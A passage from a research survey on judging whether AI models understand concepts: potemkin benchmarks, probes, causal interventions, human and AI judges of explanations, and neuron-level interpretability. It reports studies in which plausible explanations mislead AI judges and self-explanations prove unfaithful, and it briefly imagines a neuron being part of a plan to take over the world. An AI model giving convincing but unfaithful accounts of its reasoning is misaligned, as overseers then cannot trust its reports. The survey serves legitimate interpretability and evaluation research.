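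The models contradicted themselves in about 11 per cent of cases (0.22 on the doubled scale). GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in more than 30 per cent, and the reasoning model o3-mini in fewer than 2 per cent. The researchers conclude that models hold conflicting representations of the same idea. But they did not examine the models' internal activity, and a model with one good idea of a haiku could produce the same result by writing a bad haiku and later noticing the mistake, which a teacher would usually count in a pupil's favour.

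Self-disagreement is also hard to represent in the formal framework. An interpretation assigns one value to each text, but a model that generates a poem as a haiku and then classifies it as not a haiku has in effect assigned it both values. GPT-4o may therefore have no single interpretation f to compare with f*.

The second, automated procedure needs no human labels. The researchers give a model a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. If it answers correctly, they have it write and answer five related questions, then write a second version of each answer that contains a subtle error. The same model then grades both versions, and every grade that differs from the expected one counts as a potemkin.

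In one example, after answering a question about second cousins, the model wrote a new question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they are third cousins, then graded that answer as wrong.

The overall rate was 0.62, or 31 per cent of the grades. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkins, since an unexpected grade means that the model got something wrong, and a wrong answer that it also grades wrongly goes unnoticed. It is a lower bound on how often at least one step goes wrong, but the cause may not be a misunderstood concept. For example, if the model fails to introduce a real error and the grader rightly marks the answer as correct, that still counts as a potemkin. The LessWrong post describes o3-mini's results as puzzling, because the model almost never contradicted its own examples but had a rate of 33 per cent here.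 The additional steps may partly explain the difference.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the original benchmark on 2026 models. The closest study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), extended the test of self-disagreement to 491 concepts and ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when they judged their own examples and 0.67 when they judged their own non-examples. The earlier result of 0.22 corresponds to 0.78 on this scale, midway between the two averages. The comparison is rough because the concepts and prompts were different, but it gives little sign of progress.

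In a harder test, each model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then tried to solve its own version. The average score was 0.40, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, which is within the margin of error of chance.

Checking whether a model agrees with itself is a poor substitute for checking its answers. When Mancoridis and Hitzig compared ten models on medical cases, the more self-consistent ones repeated more of the mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The sample was small, but the finding makes sense, because a model that always applies the same wrong rule is perfectly consistent.

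The strongest models apply definitions very well when the prompt supplies them. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, tested models on 1,244 items in which the prompt gives a familiar word a new meaning. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning in 99.8 per cent of them, GPT-5.6 Terra in 95.0 per cent and the smaller DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 63.0 per cent. This test differs from the potemkin benchmark, where models had to rely on what they already knew about a concept. Still, it shows that the best models no longer typically fail to apply a stated definition, at least when applying it takes little further work.

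### One pattern, two verdicts

When a model states a rule correctly but applies it poorly, the potemkin paper interprets this as a lack of understanding, while the ConceptARC study interprets it as hidden competence. They could both be right, because a correct statement is stronger evidence of understanding in ConceptARC. A model can repeat the definition of a haiku, which appears in many texts. But a ConceptARC rule is new to the model and has to be worked out from the demonstrations, so stating it correctly already shows some success in using the concept.

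ConceptARC also provides separate evidence of an obstacle, because the same models did far better when the grids were given as text. Mancoridis and colleagues have no such comparison, but an obstacle is easy to imagine for haikus. A language model receives text in tokens and has to infer how many syllables each word has. Someone learning English from books could likewise know exactly what a haiku is and still miscount the syllables.

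*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) generalises the less favourable reading. Its example is two models that explain perfectly how to compare decimal numbers and then compare them wrongly. It argues that models develop separate pathways for knowing about a procedure and for carrying it out, and that their architecture allows only approximate execution. But approximate execution need not cause errors, since the small networks that learn modular addition also work by approximation and get every sum right.

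We can separate the readings by removing one possible obstacle at a time. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) did this in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* for questions about pictures, such as what year a pictured actor was born. They first checked that the model recognised the actor by asking whether the picture showed that person and then whether it showed each of three others. If the model recognised the actor but got the year wrong, they asked again with the actor's name in the question. A right answer then meant the model knew the fact but had failed to retrieve it when given the picture without the name. When they predicted these failure types and used the predictions to choose the help each model received, accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points.

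The same method would work for haikus. An evaluator could again show the model the poems it misjudged, this time with the syllable count beside each line. If the model now judges them correctly, and also miscounts syllables in ordinary prose, its mistakes came from miscounting. If it still accepts a poem labelled 6-6-5, it is not applying the rule it stated. These labels can give away the answer, though, because "5-7-5" matches the textbook definition word for word. An invented form, such as one in which each line has two fewer syllables than the one before, would be safer because the model would have to use the numbers.

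For ConceptARC, the evaluator would keep the rule that the model wrote from the images and give the model an exact text description of the test grid. A correct answer would support the view that the model had a competence its earlier answer didn't show. If the model still failed, either the problem would arise at some step after seeing the grid, or the model could write the rule but not use it.

Some factors are still hard to classify. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly in 51 per cent of cases when the solution was a likely sentence, but in 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. The model's preference for likely text seems to have hindered it when the solution was unlikely, but probably helped it guess the likely solutions. So by Millière and Rathkopf's criterion the preference is not an auxiliary factor, because it also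 explains some of the successes.

Behaviour alone cannot show whether a model uses its definition when it judges an example. With an openly available model, researchers could alter the internal activity behind the definition until the model described a haiku as 5-8-5, then check whether its judgements of poems changed to match. If they didn't, the definition and the judgements would come from separate mechanisms, as *Comprehension Without Competence* proposes. The judgements could still be good. Claude, for example, adds correctly but by a different method from the one it describes.

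## Probes that find simple features and miss complex ones

To test whether a model uses its definition of a haiku when it judges poems, researchers would first have to find that definition in the model's internal activity. When researchers can name a property in advance, they usually look for it with a probe.

### What a successful probe shows

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model registers parts of speech. She runs thousands of sentences through it and records its internal activity at each word, along with the word's part of speech. She then trains a probe, without changing the language model, to predict the part of speech from the activity alone, and tests it on new sentences. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activity for each part of speech and picks the highest. More flexible probes have their own layers of neurons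 and can find more complicated patterns.

High accuracy shows that the information is present in the activity, but the probe may have done much of the computation needed to extract it. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activity that preserves the whole input. They propose a check called a control task, which randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary a fixed part of speech, so "dog" might count as a preposition in every sentence. Grammar can't predict these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. A probe is selective if it does well on the real labels and badly on the random ones.

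A linear probe on ELMo, an early language model, got 97.2 per cent of the real labels right and 71.2 per cent of the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. This second probe's high score on the real labels is weaker evidence about ELMo, because the probe could learn random labels almost as well. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 neurons lowered the score on random labels to 80.6 per cent and hardly changed the score on real ones.

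*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe. Activity that makes each word easy to identify also makes it easy to learn an arbitrary label for each word. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which reflects both the probe's accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it.

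Researchers still adapt control tasks to new questions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a chain of thought would help a model recover the right answer. Early states helped more often, so a probe could have done well just by recognising a state's position in the chain. To rule this out, the paper used a control that shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

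Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) set three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the property. A probe tests only the first condition.

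### One easy feature and one hard one

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) reports experiments on small networks trained on tasks designed for the purpose. In the main experiment, the input was a list of 32 zeros and ones, and the network had to report two features of it. The easy feature was the value of one particular input. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. If the four are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the sum is 3 and the answer is yes. Changing any one of them reverses the answer, so knowing only three of them gives no clue to it. The easy feature is linear, meaning that a weighted sum of the inputs is enough to compute it, and the hard one is not.

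The network learned to get both answers right on every new input. In its last layer before the output, the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variation in activity and the hard one about 5 per cent. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while it was learning the hard one.

The small share doesn't mean that the hard feature was unimportant. By pushing the activity in the direction associated with one feature, the researchers could reverse the network's answers for that feature without changing its other answers. Reversing the answers for the hard feature took a smaller push. Conversely, a linear probe could read the easy feature with at least 98 per cent accuracy from the same layer of an untrained network, which had not learned to use it.

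In the trained network's last layer, a linear probe for the hard feature would also succeed, because the network's output is itself a weighted sum of that layer's activity. A linear probe can do worse on earlier layers. Suppose one of them holds only the number of ones among the four inputs, from 0 to 4. A linear probe can split this scale at only one point, but odd and even numbers alternate along it. The best split is right for only 11 of the 16 possible input combinations, even though the count determines the answer. A more flexible probe could get all 16 right, but with enough training it could also do so from the raw inputs, before the network has computed anything.

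### Why the easy feature dominates

The easy feature takes up more of the network's activity than the hard one, partly because the network learns it almost immediately, and features learned early tend to take up more activity. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

The rest comes from the number of different ways to compute a hard feature. In a smaller version with two inputs, X and Y, the network must report whether exactly one of them is 1. It can check that at least one is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it can check for "only X" and "only Y" and accept either. The table shows the intermediate results for each method.

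| X | Y | At least one | Not both | Only X | Only Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first method has the same intermediate results for 0, 1 as for 1, 0, so those results don't show which input was 1. The second has the same results for 0, 0 as for 1, 1. Each method discards information that the other keeps, so no formula can convert either set of results into the other, while the easy feature has no such alternative methods.

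Measuring only how activity varies with the final answer misses the variation from these intermediate steps. Lampinen and colleagues therefore also counted variation linked to any combination of the hard feature's inputs. A large gap between the two features remained in networks that had learned them together, but it disappeared in networks that had learned the hard one first. So the intermediate steps and the order of learning together account for the imbalance, at least in these networks.

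Researchers can't just correct for a known preference for simplicity, because other factors also affect how strongly a network represents a feature. Features that were rare in the training data accounted for less of the network's activity. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. One combination of training settings slightly favoured the hard feature.

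### How summaries and comparisons mislead

A network's internal activity has too many dimensions to look at directly, so researchers often summarise it with principal component analysis, which replaces the long list of numbers with a few new ones that preserve as much of the variation as possible. When Lampinen and colleagues plotted the first two components, the activity formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. The hard feature had no visible effect. When they kept only those two components, the network still got every answer about the easy feature right, but its answers about the hard feature were at chance level. They had to keep at least four components before those answers improved.

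Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to split a model's activity into many features, may have a similar bias. They are trained to reconstruct the activity accurately, and a feature that explains little of the variation contributes little to the reconstruction.

Comparisons between networks can mislead in the same way. Representational similarity analysis measures the distance between a network's activity patterns for each pair of inputs, does the same for a second network, and correlates the two sets of distances. In a simplified example of a network with both tasks, the easy feature moves the activity by 10 units and the hard one moves it by 3 in a perpendicular direction. The easy feature then has about eleven times the variance of the hard one, close to the ratio in the experiment.

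| Feature in which two inputs differ | Distance, both tasks | Distance, easy task only | Distance, hard task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Hard | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Both | 10.4 | 10 | 10 |

The distances for the network with both tasks correlate at 0.999 with those for the easy task and at −0.45 with those for the hard task. An evaluator would conclude that this network does only the easy task.

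The real networks showed the same pattern. Networks trained on the same hard task didn't look very similar to each other, presumably because they had found different ways to solve it. In some comparisons, they looked more like networks that computed easier features than like each other.

### Correct answers from unreadable activity

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example from cryptography, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The result is also encrypted, so only someone with the key can read it.

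A toy version adds 8 and 6 on a clock face. The owner of the numbers adds a random mask to each, say 5 to the 8 and 11 to the 6, which gives 1 and 5. The machine adds these and returns 6. The owner subtracts both masks and gets 2, the correct answer. If the owner picks new random masks every time, each number the machine handles is equally likely to have any value on the clock, whatever the original was. Although the machine adds correctly every time, no probe that sees only its activity could beat chance at guessing the original numbers or their sum.

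Existing fully homomorphic encryption schemes can perform any series of additions and multiplications on encrypted data. The encrypted data still contain the information, but extracting it without the key is impractical. A system can therefore compute correctly in a form that an observer can't read. This doesn't suggest that trained networks encrypt their activity. The method is too slow for many uses, and similar practical limits may push networks towards simpler forms.

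A failed probe is weak evidence that a model lacks a concept. A researcher could try to strengthen that evidence by using the same kind of probe on an equally complicated feature that the model is known to compute. If the probe misses that feature too, the first failure means very little.

Successful probes have a different limitation. They find only what someone thought to look for. Lampinen and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because the light is better there. The features found will tend to be simple ones that researchers already have names for. If a model solves a task by an unfamiliar method, probes may miss that method even if every feature they find is correctly identified.

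### What causal interventions add

Causal interventions can test whether a model uses what a probe has found. A common one is to delete the direction in the model's activity that the probe relies on and see whether the model does worse. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that deleting that direction often doesn't remove the information.

Suppose a model stores the same fact in two places and a probe reads the first copy. If a researcher deletes that copy, the old probe fails, but a newly trained one can read the second copy perfectly. The model's performance drops sharply if it was using the first copy and stays the same if it was using the second. Neither result shows whether the model needs the fact, because the second copy is still there.

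Jiang found that newly trained probes recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. In a network that tracked the depth of nested brackets, deleting one direction reduced the network's accuracy by nearly a third, although a new probe could still read the depth perfectly. Jiang then kept deleting directions until linear probes could no longer find the information. This reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71 and 89 per cent, while random deletions of the same size reduced it by less than 3 per cent. Most of the models' accuracy therefore depended on activity that had seemed irrelevant. But the method removes only what a linear probe can find, so it may miss more complicated features.

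An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. If a model carries when it adds, some part of its activity should indicate whether a sum needs a carry. Copying that activity from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, into 27 + 64, which does, should therefore change the second sum's answer from 91 to 81.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a search procedure to find such a signal in Llama 3.1 8B, and it found one that worked. But when they deleted the signal from the model's activity, accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't need the signal to add, though not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a deletion.

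In their explanation, the search had linked two unrelated directions. One direction separates sums with a carry from sums without one, and pushing the activity along the other changes the tens digit. They call the result a parasite feature. The same procedure could also link the carry to changes by amounts other than ten. In another model, it made the gender of a noun control whether the verb was singular or plural, so that "the woman" led to "are". No one would believe the model had learned that rule, but a researcher who expected a model to carry, as taught in school, could have taken the successful intervention on the carry as confirmation.

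The more freedom the search has, the less its success means. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted search can match any algorithm to any network. In its experiments, the search found a perfect match even in untrained language models that could not do the task, which was to work out who receives something in a sentence about two friends. The match failed when the test sentences used new names.

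Flexible probes raise the same problem. Geiger and colleagues accept that the result depends on which transformations of the activity researchers allow, and suggest that prediction and generalisation should guide the choice. That would exclude the match with untrained models, but not the parasite features, which also worked on test examples that were not used in the search.

### When several causal accounts fit

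A network can also have more than one explanation that passes the causal tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to report whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every subnetwork, and 85 solved the task perfectly on their own. On average, there were 536 consistent ways to interpret the neurons in each of these subnetworks as logical steps.

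They also worked in the other direction, starting with two possible algorithms and looking for places in the network where each might run. They found 159 places that passed every intervention, including some for each algorithm. Of the many other small networks they tested this way, fewer than 2 per cent had only one such match. Networks that had to learn several tasks at once had fewer possible explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. The problem also appeared in a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, whose final layers contained 3,209 subnetworks that worked.

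Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation may not need to be unique if it helps people predict and control the system. For judging competence, this seems reasonable as long as all the explanations predict the same answers on new cases, but less so when they predict different failures. For example, the Clock and Pizza algorithms both place numbers on a circle, but only Pizza works poorly when the numbers are on opposite sides. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims, such as the assumption that the parts they found include every route to the answer.

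Lampinen and colleagues still think internal activity is worth analysing. The strong features that researchers find do affect the network's behaviour. The network with both tasks looks like the one with the easy task because they share that task. The imbalance can also affect later learning. New classifiers trained on the network's activity relied more on the easy feature when both features predicted the answer equally well. The researchers think the biases mainly limit how complete an explanation can be.

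Interventions don't remove this limit, because researchers usually intervene on features that other methods have already found. A strong intervention on one feature can also drown out the contribution of another, so that the first looks like the only cause. The 2025 paper by Lampinen and colleagues recommends describing a system's behaviour as fully as possible and then asking which internal features account for each part of it. In the small network, a researcher would soon notice that the easy feature explains only one of the two answers and keep looking. Language models do too many things for anyone to list, so a missing feature is much easier to overlook.

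## Explanations that look right to human readers

Causal interventions test an already proposed account of a network. People usually decide which accounts to propose and when one makes sense, so a preference for familiar explanations could affect all the methods described so far. Researchers can test for this preference by showing readers explanations and comparing their opinions with what the AI relies on.

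### Rating an AI that relies on the background

In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) asked 59 people to rate an AI that classified pictures of trespassers near railway tracks as dangerous or not dangerous. The researchers simulated the AI, so they controlled what it seemed to rely on.

Participants first saw a picture with the AI's decision and said whether the decision was correct. They then saw five other pictures that the AI supposedly treated as similar, and rated from 0 to 100 how well it had done its job. All five pictures share a feature with the original if the AI relies on that feature, but only two or three do if the AI ignores it. Suppose the original shows a man close to the tracks in front of a shed. Five pictures of people close to the tracks, with various backgrounds, suggest that the AI uses distance. Five pictures of the same shed, with people at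 various distances, suggest that it has learned a shortcut and will fail in other places.

Müller and Klausing independently varied four features of the pictures: the person's distance from the tracks, direction and action, and the background. The first three affect how much danger the person is in, but the background didn't, because all the pictures came from one railway testing facility and their backgrounds differed only superficially. The table shows the average ratings.

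| Feature | Same in all five pictures | Varied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 |

People who were looking for shortcuts should have given higher ratings when the background varied, but the ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.10). The two averages were within five points of each other for 40 of the 59 participants. Another 14 preferred the same background, and only 5 preferred a varied one.

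In some combinations, participants as a group did prefer the same background, most clearly when distance and direction varied and the action stayed the same. In those trials, the AI seemed to have kept the background but lost most of the features that make a scene dangerous, as it would if it were using a shortcut. When all three relevant features matched, the background made no difference.

Participants had watched a video warning that the five pictures could be too similar, and that the AI might then fail to recognise other images. Müller and Klausing suspect that participants answered an easier question than the one they faced, and may have checked whether the features they cared about were present without asking what the AI was using. The wording may have encouraged this, since an AI can do its job well on one picture and still rely on the wrong thing. The participants were also novices.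 Earlier studies found that people could detect a bias when the explanation isolated it, for example as a watermark on a medical scan.

### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

The railway study is only indirect evidence about the preference for familiar strategies, because it concerns similar pictures. Explanations in words are closer to the cases in earlier sections. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, with and without its explanation of an earlier answer. The explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or 14 more correct predictions across 700 questions.

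The explanations may still have contained useful information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used other language models as the predictors, and explanations from every model it tested improved their predictions. For the best models, explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that were wrong without them. The two experiments used different questions, so it isn't clear whether people are worse than models at using an explanation or had a harder task.

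Readers also find it hard to tell which steps in a chain of thought affect later ones. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, gave 80 people 50 questions about chains that two models had written for easy arithmetic problems. For each question, participants saw a marked sentence and chose which of four earlier sentences would change it if removed. They were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

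In one example, James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the marked sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader would naturally choose the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint. The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because when that sentence was deleted, the model wrote about what it should find first. If the sentence giving the length were deleted, the model could still get the length from the original problem. The reader's choice is therefore a reasonable account of where the 60 metres came from. The low score shows that people can't predict how deleting a sentence changes a model's text, which is a narrower failure than misunderstanding how it solved the problem.

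When people make decisions with an AI's help, convincing explanations often make them rely on it more without making them more accurate. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found this, and also found that people who saw only the AI's prediction already relied on it more when it was right. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), a study of bias in news articles, explanations raised people's confidence even when the AI's label differed from the reference label. One reason may be that people don't read the explanations closely. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that they often skipped the details, especially when the AI agreed with them.

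*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a clear counterexample. People answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI. They corrected 47.5 per cent of the AI's errors when they saw its explanations, compared with 27.5 per cent when they saw only its answers. They also agreed more often with its correct answers, and their overall accuracy rose from 48.5 to 72.5 per cent. Explanations may have helped more here because readers can check an LSAT argument against the question but have less to check in a claim that an article is biased, although the studies differ in other ways too.

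Some methods of scoring explanations are designed to favor familiar ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes how researchers often measure plausibility by comparing the words that an explanation highlights with the words that people highlighted. A model that relied on an unusual clue and reported it faithfully would get a low score. The comparison is therefore a reasonable measure of plausibility but not of faithfulness.

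*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) measured both how faithful models' explanations are and how closely they match human reasons. It asked models to explain a decision by editing the text so that the decision would change. If the model decided differently on the edited text, the explanation was faithful in this respect. Larger models' explanations were more faithful, and their edits matched human reasons more closely. But asking models for reasons to guide their edits made the explanations look more human while making them less faithful. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found that training image classifiers to give more plausible explanations did not reliably make those explanations more faithful. So plausibility and faithfulness can improve together, but an evaluator can't infer one from the other.

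### AI judges

An evaluator might use a language model as the judge to avoid human preferences. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in this role. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and had to accept or reject the answer. The researchers kept the answers fixed and changed only the accompanying explanations. The table gives averages over the 14 judges, in per cent.

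| Explanation with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 23.3 |
| Plain justification | 29.7 | 12.6 |
| Chain of thought | 28.6 | 11.7 |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9 | 12.6 |

The explanations made the judges more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. The judges' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not clearly change, and their accuracy fell by less than 2 points, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would hardly notice the problem. On average, a plain justification increased acceptance as much as a persuasive argument did.

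Even after calling a wrong answer definitely incorrect, judges accepted the same answer in 36 to 39 per cent of cases when it came with a plausible explanation, compared with 10 per cent when it came with empty text in the form of an explanation. Explanations taken from other questions made all 14 judges stricter. The judges were therefore responding to the content of the explanations, but they did not check it well enough against the image.

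Two judges were exceptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly ignored the explanations, and GPT-5.6 Luna used them to tell right answers from wrong ones more accurately, although it became too lenient on another set of images. The experiment measures whether judges recognise a wrong answer, not whether the explanations were faithful. A faithful account of how a model made its mistake could mislead a judge just as easily if it read well.

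### Readability as a score

A language model has too many internal parts for people to interpret by hand, so researchers have automated the work and devised a score for readability. They often begin with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that reproduces the model's internal activity using a very large set of units, only a few of which may be active at once. Each unit stands for a fixed pattern, so the autoencoder rewrites a long list of numbers as a short list of patterns. For a sentence about fog on the Golden Gate Bridge, the list might include one pattern for the bridge and another for weather.

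Another language model then reads passages in which a unit was active and writes a label for it, such as "bridges". To score the label, researchers give it to a model with some passages and ask the model to work out where the unit was active. A high score means the label describes the unit's activity well. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that the label depends only on what activates the unit, not on what the unit does to the model's output. When they changed the activity of such units in Llama 3.1, the effects depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the change and the context.

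Researchers had reason to distrust readability as a measure long before sparse autoencoders became popular. Topic models sort a document collection's vocabulary into lists of related words, such as "goal, match, league, striker". Researchers usually judged these models by how well they predicted the words in new documents. In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Jonathan Chang and colleagues added an unrelated word to each list and asked people to find it, which is easy only if the rest of the list makes sense. Models that predicted new documents better sometimes produced lists that made less sense to people.

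Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and found that the maps from some methods barely changed. A map that outlines a bird just as neatly when the network can no longer recognise birds can't explain how the trained network recognised them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws the same conclusion about any method whose output stays much the same when the weights are randomised.

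In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the test to sparse autoencoders, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made several random versions of each model, for example by replacing all the weights with random numbers of similar size. They then trained autoencoders on the trained and random versions, had a large Llama model label 100 units from each autoencoder, and scored the labels. In many settings, the scores for the random networks were close to those for the trained ones, especially in the larger models.

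The random networks couldn't predict text, so a network with no competence at all can still get a good labelling score. The labels may still have been accurate. Even a network with random weights turns the word "Tuesday" into a fairly consistent pattern of activity. An autoencoder can devote a unit to that pattern, and "the word Tuesday" is then an accurate label for it. In a control version that gave each word a new random pattern every time it occurred, the scores fell almost to chance.

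Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words activated each unit. Units in the random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, while units in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range, which suggests more abstract features. The scores didn't reflect this difference because they measure how well a label fits a unit, and simple units are easy to label. Probes have a similar problem, since they can detect an easy feature in an untrained network.

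Heap and colleagues tested one family of models and looked at average scores, and they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. Other researchers had found clear differences between the two in very small language models and in models of chess.

### Neurons that may be readable after all

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation, superposition, was that networks have fewer neurons than concepts to represent, so they pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, who had helped propose superposition, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that it was mostly the wrong explanation.

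The best-known example was a neuron in an older image model that responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, it also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activity in the opposite direction. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he counted positive and negative activity separately and estimated that roughly 90 per cent of neurons have one main function. About 7 per cent have two related functions, and he does not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent.

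How much of a network people can interpret depends partly on the people and their tools. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, and now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a sample of 500 from the same network. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes Cammarata's example of a neuron that responded to "pr" and to strings of apparently random characters. The neuron looked arbitrary to people who couldn't read the strings, which were encoded web addresses that turned out to contain words with "pr" when decoded.

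But people can find something in common between almost any two things if they try hard enough, and a label such as "V shape" is easier to believe once somebody has suggested it. Neel Nanda objected that Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose. Mowshowitz also warns against comparing the 1.7 per cent directly with the 90 per cent. To be more than an appealing description, the V-shape account must correctly predict the neuron's response to new images, as it seems to do for foxes and flames.

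Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, studied what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active for two questions with little in common, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron made the word "John" more likely, but an automatic label based on its inputs did not mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off and by moving their outputs to other layers, rather than relying on readability alone.

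These findings weaken the belief that people cannot read a network without first training another network to untangle it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had reached a similar view in January, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained for the purpose.

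People can understand what individual neurons respond to without understanding the model's overall strategy. Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that, when active together with a neuron for socks, could be part of a plan to take over the world. When researchers studied how Claude does addition, many individual features were easy to name, but the method as a whole was unfamiliar. Neurons that are easy to interpret are also not necessarily important. The Register's *DeepMind boffins brain-damage AI to find out what makes it tick* (2018) describes an experiment in which researchers deleted the most easily interpreted neurons in image classifiers, and performance hardly changed.

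### Checks that depend less on how an explanation reads

Random baselines show how much of a score comes from the method itself. If people found one main meaning in 90 per cent of a model's neurons, that would be little evidence that neurons are special if they also found one in 80 per cent of randomly chosen directions in the model's activity, but much stronger evidence if they found one in only 10 per cent. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) include such baselines in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, and conclude that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely. The best baseline depends on the claim. Researchers can compare neurons with random directions in the same trained network to test whether the neurons are special, or compare the trained network with one that has random weights to test whether training produced what they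 found.

Raters should also not know which items are the baselines. A researcher who hopes that neurons are readable will probably try harder to find a common theme in images from a real neuron than in images from a random direction. Mixing the two sets and hiding their origin removes that bias. But a blind rater may still prefer a familiar idea such as "V shape" to an accurate description that takes a paragraph.

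Asking people to predict behaviour deals with that preference more directly. Müller and Klausing's participants could have seen the five similar pictures and then predicted the AI's decision about the same person in front of a different background. Anyone who ignored the background would have made mistakes, however sensible the pictures looked. A strange explanation can do better on such a test than a familiar one. Someone who believed Claude's claim that it carries digits would correctly predict its answers to most sums, so the test should include cases where carrying and Claude's actual method lead to different results, such as interventions on the features for the last digit.

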